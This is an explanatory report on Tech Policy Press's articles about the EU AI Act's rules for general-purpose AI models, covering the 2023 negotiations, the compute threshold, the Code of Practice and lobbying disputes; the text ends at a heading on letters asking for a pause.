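# Tech Policy Press on the EU AI Act and Its General-Purpose AI Rules

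## The publication and the rules it covered

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy. Since 2023 it has run articles and podcasts on the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Much of this coverage concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. These models can perform many tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Most of the writers are outside contributors, such as lawyers and advocates, so it matters who wrote each piece and in what role.

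### The outlet and its editor

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded the outlet, and most of its initial funding came from them and from small individual donations. Hendrix is now its chief executive and editor, and Jones chairs the board. According to Tech Policy Press' short profile *Justin Hendrix*, Hendrix teaches at New York University's engineering school. He previously ran NYC Media Lab and worked at *The Economist* for over a decade, including in business development, according to the same profile.

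Grants now pay for much of the work. Tech Policy Press' *About Us* lists the funders by year but not the amounts they gave. The Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network appear in 2022, when the Omidyar grant paid for a study of weaknesses in encrypted messaging apps. Reset.tech, an advocacy group concerned with online threats to democracy, gave grants in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 list also includes the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Knight and Omidyar again, and a donation from the search company DuckDuckGo. None of the funders develops general-purpose models, though DuckDuckGo competes with Google, which does. The editors say that donors have no influence over what they publish, and disclose that they occasionally run articles by people whose organisations share a funder with the outlet.

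The outlet's stated purpose is to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and concentration of power comes first among its concerns. Its opinion writers probably include more critics of large technology companies than defenders. That doesn't make any one article wrong, but counting its articles for and against a rule would mostly measure who sent in drafts and which ones the editors liked.

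Tech Policy Press' *Contributor Guidelines* call for a finished article, typically 800 to 1,500 words long, that the writer has not offered elsewhere. The editors receive far more submissions than they can publish, and they generally favor analysis and pieces tied to current news over opinion. They reject academic papers, anything with footnotes, and text written wholly or substantially by AI tools. Contributors must disclose any affiliation or funding relevant to their subject.

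The outlet doesn't pay contributors. This probably favours people who are already paid by an employer or advocacy group to think about the topic, so the biography at the foot of an article is worth reading.

### What the labels mean

Recent pieces carry a label above the headline. The guidelines define two of these labels. "Analysis" is evidence-based explanation of a policy debate, a law or a piece of research. "Perspective" is opinion in which the author takes a position on what should happen and what to do about it. The outlet also uses "News" for reports of events and "Podcast" for recorded conversations.

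Three items from December 2025 show why the difference matters. On 12 December the outlet ran a News report on President Trump's signing of an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI. The same day it ran a Perspective by the law professor Olivier Sylvain, who argued that the order would fail in court. Two days later Hendrix (2025) interviewed Sylvain for the podcast in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*. The prediction about the courts is Sylvain's, and crediting it to Hendrix or Tech Policy Press would misreport both. Under the outlet's standing disclaimer, opinions belong to their authors and don't necessarily reflect the views of the publication, its board or its masthead.

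Some older pieces have no label. One is *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), which explained that year's negotiations over the law. Kohn and van Neerven both worked at the law firm Taylor Wessing and drew the piece from an analysis on the firm's website. It reads as legal analysis, but readers have to work that out from the text and the biographies.

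### Two sets of rules in one law

The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models, and the two are easy to confuse. A high-risk system is an AI application in a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Its rules depend on what the application is for. The rules for general-purpose models apply to whoever develops the model and puts it on the market, whatever customers later do with it. (Negotiators in 2023 mostly said "foundation model" for roughly the same thing.)

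If one company trains a language model and another builds it into software that ranks job applicants, the first must follow the rules for general-purpose models and the second must follow those for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules include requirements for risk management, data quality and a quality management system. The first company must give the second enough documentation to meet them.

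The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has sole authority over general-purpose models and exercises it through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office the only supervisor for most systems that come from the same corporate group as the underlying model. It also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

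The rules bind any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the European Commission explains in its guidance. They therefore reach American and Chinese developers. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds its own model into a system and offers that system has normally placed the model on the market too. An exception applies only if the company uses the model solely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not carry systemic risk. Companies that adapt someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

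### What every model provider must do

Article 53 holds the basic duties. In the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 53*, current to 27 July 2026, a provider must:

- write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
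- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the notices with which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The public therefore gets the training summary, while the technical documentation goes to regulators who ask for it.

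Developers get a partial exemption if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. They can skip both kinds of documentation but still need a copyright policy and a training summary. They lose the exemption if the model carries systemic risk.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

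In the Act, "systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread through the many products built on one model. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so the law uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

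A common rule of thumb gives a feel for the number. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, that comes to

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the line. With twice as much text the developer would be well over it.

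Compute is a practical test because a developer can estimate it from the planned size of the training run, before there is a finished model to examine. But as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss some strong models. The legislators anticipated this, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Digital Omnibus on AI confirms that such an amendment takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states objects within three months. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

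The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the model's results in capability evaluations, its number of users and its access to tools. Article 52 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold, or once it becomes clear that it will. The provider may then contest the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks.

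Providers in the systemic-risk class must meet every obligation in Article 53 and four more in *Article 55*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the Union, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

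"Adequate" and "state of the art" are imprecise terms. A company could not tell from Article 55 alone which tests to run, or how many would satisfy the Commission. The legislators left that detail to a separate document.

### The Code of Practice

That document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its legal basis is Article 56, which directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The article set a deadline of 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began.

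Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on successive drafts. Writers in Tech Policy Press and elsewhere disputed how much the companies had shaped the final text.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for recording the information that Article 53 requires from developers, and the copyright chapter sets out practical measures for the copyright policy. Both chapters are open to all providers. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and it sets out concrete practices for managing that risk under Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists four working groups for the drafting.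 Three dealt with safety and security, and one handled both transparency and copyright.

Companies must meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55 whether or not they sign the Code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show compliance, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance and wait for the Commission to assess them.

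The recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which explain the reasons for that law, state that following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, even for signatories. Only a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, carries such a presumption. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", which appears in the earlier wording preserved by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and publishes the assessment. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes the Code as "co-regulatory", which is a fair description because signing is voluntary but the underlying duties are mandatory.

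The Commission's current list has 21 full signatories. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and IBM, as well as the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, whose worries about regulation had contributed to the 2023 dispute. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in another way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and is still not on the list. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also absent.

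The list has also shrunk. An earlier version of the European Commission's page had 28 full signatories. Eight of them, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, no longer appear, and one new name, AI Studio Delta, has been added. The Commission gives no reason for the departures. None of the best-known developers has left, so the change matters little for the models that most people use.

### Dates and fines

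| Date | What it means for general-purpose models | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Article 113 |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines | Articles 101 and 113 |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply | Article 111(3) |

For one year, providers had binding duties, but no regulator had the power to fine them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

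Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €3 billion. For smaller companies the maximum is €15 million, which could exceed a start-up's annual revenue.

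## A legal explainer of the 2023 dispute over foundation models

In November 2023 a dispute over general-purpose models threatened to block the whole AI Act. The law was then in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission agree on a final text. On 29 November, a week before the last scheduled round, Tech Policy Press published an explainer on the dispute, written by Kohn, an associate at Taylor Wessing, and van Neerven, a paralegal there.

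### Two years of drafts

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no provision on foundation models or general-purpose AI, which most of the public had not yet heard of. Kohn and van Neerven recount how the draft then changed under three successive presidencies of the Council, which rotate between member states every six months. Slovenia added an Article 52a, which left general-purpose AI outside the law unless somebody sold or used it for a purpose the law already covered. France proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that customers might use in a high-risk system. The Czech presidency proposed that such AI meet every high-risk requirement.

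The Council's position was less strict than that suggests, because its Article 4b also let the Commission adjust the requirements for general-purpose systems. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that Spain's presidency sent to member states' ambassadors on 28 November, describes this provision.

Parliament took a different approach in June 2023. Its Article 28b introduced the term "foundation model" into the text and placed duties on the developers of all such models, whatever their risk category. Parliament wanted to regulate the model before anyone had built it into a product, while the Council wanted to regulate systems that could end up in high-risk uses.

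### The breakdown in November

At the trilogue of 24 October, the negotiators explored a tiered approach, with stricter duties only for the most powerful models. Kohn and van Neerven write that agreement on it "initially appeared to be on the cards". But the meeting produced no agreement on foundation models, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 24 November.

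The two lawyers go too far when they add that Parliament had abandoned its plan for rules covering all foundation models. The draft that Spain presented on 5 November, which they describe in the next paragraph, still required every provider to supply technical documentation and proof of compliance with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in a public database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

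The talks then broke down. According to the article, member states objected to any regulation of foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The article seems to merge two meetings. The working party is a committee of member states, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a separate technical trilogue on 10 November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported three days later that they left together because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate.

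The correction changes the meaning of the walkout. Spain could no longer speak for the member states, so Parliament had nobody to bargain with. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was in the room. He recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he put the Act's chances at 10% at most as they left, and was back to 50% by the following Wednesday.

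That same Wednesday, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, suggested in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* that negotiators could resolve the dispute by leaving the rules for foundation models out of the Act and setting them later through implementing acts. He added that this was "not the desired scenario".

### What France, Germany and Italy wanted

Kohn and van Neerven attribute the three governments' position mainly to commercial interest. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals, which already had far more computing power, money, data and talent. Aleph Alpha had recently obtained a $500 million funding commitment, and on this view regulation would slow European developers just as they were catching up. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI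 regulation is in serious doubt*, added that Mistral's lobbying was led by Cédric O, a cofounder who had been President Macron's digital economy minister until 2022.

The article doesn't explain why two European start-ups opposed the tiered approach, even though it would mainly have burdened the largest developers, most of them outside Europe. The start-ups probably hoped to build models of that size themselves. Google opposed the approach too. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from October, warned against a "multi-tier framework" and urged negotiators to reject a proposed tier for "general purpose systems at scale".

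The governments also had a legal argument, which the article covers only briefly. In a joint paper of 18 November, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany argued that the law should regulate uses of AI because the risks lie in how people apply it, not in the technology itself. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe needed to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete at the top level, as reported in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023).

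For foundation models, the governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document on how the model works and what its limits are. The card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies and red-teaming (adversarial testing). A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. A sanction system could follow if developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements without correcting the problem, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment. The governments opposed any second tier.

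For example, the seller of software that ranks job applicants would have carried the binding duties, and the developer of the underlying model would have had to publish a model card.

### The case for duties on developers

Parliament's side took the joint paper badly. "This is a declaration of war," an anonymous official there told Euractiv (2023).

The most detailed reply was *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI. It argued that a developer's choices about data and design carry over into every product built on the model. A company building on the model can reduce its factual errors, but biases in the training data will still affect the product. On codes of conduct, the institute pointed out that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. It also objected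 that many developers already used model cards, which Google researchers had introduced in 2019, and that the cards contained only the developer's own assessment.

Jascha Bareis argued in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that if developers carry no binding duties, the costs of compliance and liability fall on the thousands of small companies, public agencies and other users that adapt their models. The European Digital SME Alliance had raised a similar concern on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. This complicates the competitiveness argument, because far more European companies build on general-purpose models than train them.

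Both critics overstated their case against the joint paper. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the governments wanted to exempt foundation models from regulation entirely, and Bareis wrote that nobody outside the companies would check compliance. But the paper would have made model cards compulsory and given a public body some role in checking them.

Voss gave a more precise reply in a post that Meyer quotes. Even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, he wrote, and Parliament was asking for exactly those. The governments had partly conceded this by asking for red-teaming results on model cards, which only makes sense if some facts about a model have to come from its developer. The two sides still disagreed about whether anyone could punish a developer who skipped the tests, and whether the strongest models needed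 extra rules. The critics seem to have been right about punishment, since the promised sanctions depended on repeated breaches and then new policymaking. But the governments had a fair point that the proposed norms for the strongest models were untested.

### From the compromise to the law

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. Kohn and van Neerven judged that it kept the tiers but softened the regulation considerably. The table compares their description with the draft that Spain sent to member states nine days later and with the Act as adopted.

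| | Compromise of 19 November 2023, as the article describes it | Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November 2023 | Act adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | "General-purpose AI model" replaces "foundation model" | Same | Same |
| Documentation | Model cards, among other duties | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, public training summary | Same three items; regulators get the technical documentation on request |
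| Compute test | Computing power, no figure given | 10^26 operations, with a separate test of 10,000 business users | 10^25 operations |
| Codes of practice | Non-binding | Following an approved code creates a presumption of compliance | A way to show compliance; only a harmonised standard creates a presumption |
| Sanctions | None mentioned | Fines as a share of worldwide turnover, percentage left blank | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

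The new terms lasted, and they made the distinction between models and general-purpose systems that the governments had asked for. Model cards, which were central to the governments' plan, appeared in the Spanish draft only in a footnote suggesting that a recital might mention them.

Much of the rest changed in the last week. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft dated 6 December, lowered the compute threshold tenfold. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters would have crossed the old threshold at about 167 trillion tokens of training text and the new one at about 17 trillion. The draft also moved the 10,000-business-user test into a list of criteria for the Commission to weigh when it designates a model.

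Parliament also did well on who sets the threshold, which went into the Act itself, as Parliament had wanted. The Spanish draft would have had the Commission update it by implementing act, a procedure that gives member states more say. The December draft switched to delegated acts, which Parliament can block.

Spain's draft of 28 November required every provider to evaluate its model. The December draft limited that duty to models with systemic risk, but added adversarial testing and a report on energy consumption for them. The separate energy duty was later removed, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), an American law firm, did not include it in its February list of duties for these models.

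The article's remark that the compromise does not mention sanctions needs the most care. It may be accurate for the text the authors had, but it could leave readers thinking that the Commission had given up on fines. A draft summarised in Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* had already let the Commission impose sanctions on developers. The Council of the European Union's note of 28 November put the duties in one annex and the fines in another, on governance. The note was restricted and dated the day before the article appeared, so the authors may well not have seen it.

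Calling the codes "non-binding" is also correct but incomplete, because the Spanish draft already required companies that declined a code to prove compliance another way.

### What each side got

The negotiators settled the rules for models within the first 22 hours of the final trilogue, which began on 6 December. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023) noted that Berlin, Paris and to some degree Rome had wanted to reduce the stricter duties to a code of conduct but failed.

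That is broadly right, but the three governments got some of what they wanted. The final Act did not require evaluation of most models. Developers of open-source models gained a partial exemption, which Spain had only raised as a question to member states on 28 November. Companies could help write the codes they would use to show compliance. The Act's first year without fines resembles the observation period in the joint paper, but that year had a fixed end and the fines were already in the law.

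The three governments received the deal coldly, Euractiv reported, and EU countries informally tried to influence the text during the technical drafting that followed. The two tiers remained in the final Act.

### How far to rely on the article

Kohn and van Neerven are strongest when comparing drafts. They saw that the Commission's compromise had become the basis for negotiation, and the December draft marks its changes against an earlier version of that compromise. They also expected Parliament to push for stricter rules, and the text did become stricter for the most capable models.

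They are weaker on the private negotiations. They name no source for the walkout and hedge it only with "reportedly". The Tech Policy Press version also states, without attribution, that legislators were "optimistic regarding a deal" at the end of November, a remark absent from the original on Taylor Wessing's website. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that negotiators had parted two days before publication without any progress on foundation models, although they still aimed for a deal on 6 December. Meyer thought a delay into 2024 quite likely. The optimists were right, but the article gives no evidence that their view was typical.

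A smaller edit makes the attribution less clear. In the law firm's version, the words "they argue" attribute the claim that regulation would hold back European developers to Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The Tech Policy Press version drops those words and states as fact that regulation would slow the race to catch up. "In this view" appears only in the next sentence, but the whole passage is best read as the companies' case.

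News reports can also be unreliable. Parliament's June text covered all foundation models regardless of their expected impact, as TIME reported. But Reuters, in a story carried by Euronews, reported that Parliament had proposed in June a code of conduct binding only on major providers. The safest sources for this episode are the drafts and named people who were present at the negotiations, such as Zenner.

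### Hendrix's interview after the deal

The day after the negotiators finished, Hendrix spoke to Luca Bertuzzi, Euractiv's technology editor, who had covered the talks from Brussels. Tech Policy Press published the conversation on 10 December. In *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, Hendrix (2023) recalled the outlet's headline that the Act might fail over foundation models and asked how that dispute had ended.

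Bertuzzi thought the Act had come very close to failing. French and German ministers had complained earlier that week that the text was not mature and asked for more time, which he took as the usual sign of an attempt to derail a law. He still saw a small chance that the two countries would speak out against the agreement, though he didn't expect them to vote it down.

Hendrix also asked how much industry had shaped the outcome. Bertuzzi answered that large technology companies have such a poor reputation in Brussels that their lobbying tends to unite politicians against them. He said national governments are the bigger lobbyists, and in his view a company whose cofounder has direct access to the French president has "the most powerful lobbying you can have". His answer is more specific than the article's phrase about pressure from national AI companies because it identifies how a company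 could apply that pressure. Meyer's account of Cédric O's role supports the point about access, but the link between that access and France's final position rests on Bertuzzi's judgement.

In reply to another question, Bertuzzi explained that there was no finished text yet. He had worked from drafts, and the negotiators had not yet agreed on the wording of some articles. He expected publication in the spring of 2024, but it came a few months later. In his introduction, Hendrix called the Act the "most significant comprehensive effort in the world's democracies" to regulate such a technology. He did not take a side in his questions on whether the duties should fall on models or on their uses.

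## Opinion articles on the Code of Practice and on delay

The Act left the details of its rules for general-purpose AI models to the Code of Practice, and the arguments of 2023 resumed over the Code's drafts. The experts released three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version in July 2025. Most opinion writers in Tech Policy Press during those months thought industry had too much influence over the text, although the earliest thought the text asked too much of industry.

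### Whether the Code would burden small firms

Anda Bologa (2025) argued in *Navigating Europe’s AI Code of Practice Before the Clock Runs Out* that the second draft was so prescriptive it could smother innovation. Bologa, a non-resident fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, published the article on 14 February.

Bologa's article opens by wrongly stating that provisions in force since 2 February had banned "facial recognition systems and other high-risk AI systems". High-risk systems are legal, and in February 2025 the requirements for them were still 18 months away. The provisions that took effect that month prohibit a short list of practices, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out. The list includes social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and live facial recognition by police in public places.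 *Article 5* of the Act allows exceptions to the last of these, for example to find a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Most of Bologa's evidence is about European business in general. Only 8% of European companies, and 7% of small and medium-sized ones, used AI in 2023. Bologa also cites research finding that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, cut the profits of the firms it covered by 8% and hurt small technology companies twice as much. Bologa argues that a rigid Code would push small firms even further from AI.

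The comparison is flawed because the GDPR binds almost any company that handles personal data, while the Code is for companies that develop general-purpose models. A restaurant or a farm that uses AI has no duties under it. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applied two commitments to all developers of such models and another 16 only to those whose models carried systemic risk. The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be in the second group, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Small companies that build on someone else's model may even benefit, because the developer must give them documentation.

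Parts of the argument are still sound. A small European company that trains its own general-purpose model does have transparency and copyright duties. Developers could also withhold products from Europe, as Bologa says several large companies had already done, though the article gives no estimate of how much the Code would add to that. The complaint about too many metrics may have had some effect, or others may at least have shared it, since the drafters dropped all key performance indicators from the third draft a month later.

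Bologa also called the threshold of 10^25 operations outdated, because systems below it were matching the best models. (The article attributes this to "deep search", probably a slip for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.) Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) pointed out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, published in Tech Policy Press that March, that by DeepSeek's own account its R1 model fell below the threshold. But they added that the Commission could still designate R1 on other grounds, such as its number of users.

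The point also fits poorly with the rest of Bologa's case. If the threshold misses strong models, the remedy is to bring more developers under the strict rules. Those who wrote the safety chapter worried about the opposite problem, that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. Both could happen at once, because compute is only a loose measure of capability.

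### Who had access to the drafters

Four months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made nearly the opposite complaint in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They argued that the Commission had given a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, and that those companies then diluted the text by threatening not to sign. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a director at the Commission and teaches law at the College of Europe. Amin Oueslati works on European AI governance at The Future Society, a nonprofit.

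Their article gives little evidence for the charge about access, but *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025) gives a good deal. For this investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on policy, interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers. They reported that model developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen of those reportedly invited, nearly half the total, were American companies. About 350 other organisations were limited to crowded meetings, where they submitted questions beforehand, voted on them through an app and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled the organisers saying there would be room only for minor changes.

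The Commission denied any favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offered "dedicated workshops" to model developers and mentioned a plan for additional ones for civil society. Developers therefore had a separate channel, and the disagreement is over whether it was unfair. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 of the opposite imbalance, saying that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers.

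Nemitz and Oueslati's emphasis on American firms also needs correcting, because the workshops were for developers, and European ones such as Mistral and Silo AI took part. Their claim about exclusive access to the text gained some support after their article appeared. Andrews writes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that several members of the European Parliament, themselves relying on reports, complained in July that most developers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft" while nobody had consulted Parliament.

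The investigators also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, Intellera, had been bought by Accenture, a partner of several model developers. The two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, Kroet (2025) reported in June in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest but may be a political problem. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised comments for the drafters. This gave the consultants some room for influence, though nobody has shown that they used it.

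The threat not to sign is easier to establish. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil-society participant told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the Code was "going to be a joke", which explains why the threat mattered.

Nemitz and Oueslati are much less convincing when they predict what will happen to companies that reject the Code. They write that American judges will eventually treat a failure to follow it as negligence and punish it with punitive damages, but they cite no case in which a court reasoned this way about a voluntary foreign code. A company can decline to sign and still take reasonable care, and the Act allows other means of compliance. Punitive damages in the United States also generally require worse conduct than carelessness. The prediction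 may come true in some extreme case, but they give no reason to expect it as a rule.

They also urged the Commission to adopt the Code formally, perhaps in a stricter version, if the companies wouldn't sign. The Commission never did, and it has since lost that power.

### Did lobbying weaken the text?

The investigators' best evidence of influence comes from confidential papers for EU member states, in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the mandatory risks to the optional ones. The third draft made that change. It left four risks that developers of the most capable models always had to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Risks to privacy, free expression and democratic processes were optional.

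Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris criticized this change on 28 March. They argued that developers are often the only people who can inspect and clean the training data, where much discrimination and child abuse material originates. Two of the three were taking part in the drafting, and Laura Caroli had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser. The Act's negotiators also objected. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the responsible commissioner that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

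The drafters had their own legal reason for the change, so the matching phrase doesn't prove that the companies' lobbying caused it. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weaker models discriminate too, so on a strict reading discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The critics answered that the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and that a model can do systemic harm just because so many people use it. Their reading seems to fit better, because the definition also mentions a model's reach, but the wording allows both.

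All of this concerned a draft. *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Freshfields, shows that the July text moved in both directions. The table also draws on a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for the treatment of fundamental rights.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-rights risks | Optional | Developers must identify any that their model poses; the same four risks are always assessed | Stronger |
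| Copyright | Often only "best" or "reasonable" efforts | Mostly firm commitments | Stronger |
| Records of serious incidents | Keep for three years | Keep for at least five years | Stronger |
| Protection of model weights | Must withstand well-resourced non-state attackers | Developer sets and justifies its own security goal | Weaker |
| Public summaries of safety frameworks and model reports | Expected for every model with systemic risk | Not required for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one | Weaker |

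The number of safety commitments also fell from 16 to 10, but mainly because the drafters merged them.

The investigation correctly reported that the third draft was softer on copyright than the second. For instance, the third draft replaced "due diligence" on outside datasets with reasonable efforts to obtain information. The final text then removed much of the softer language, which made the investigation's finding on copyright out of date.

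Even individual critics had mixed reactions to the July changes. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that, on the eve of publication, a cross-party group of lawmakers protested against "the last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency. Brando Benifei, one of those lawmakers, also welcomed the finished Code. He told Andrews that Parliament's negotiators had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, and that developers had "obtained important concessions". In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the human rights group WITNESS called the result more balanced than earlier drafts but still too favourable to companies.

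The newspaper Dawn reported that EU officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had weakened the Code. A flat denial is hard to accept, because Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began". Lobbying probably softened the safety and publication rules, while pressure from lawmakers and rights holders moved the text in the other direction on other subjects.

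A member of the European Parliament later complained that the Code seems to sometimes excuse developers from the Act's duty to keep records of energy use. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain that position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026).

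### The letters asking for a pause

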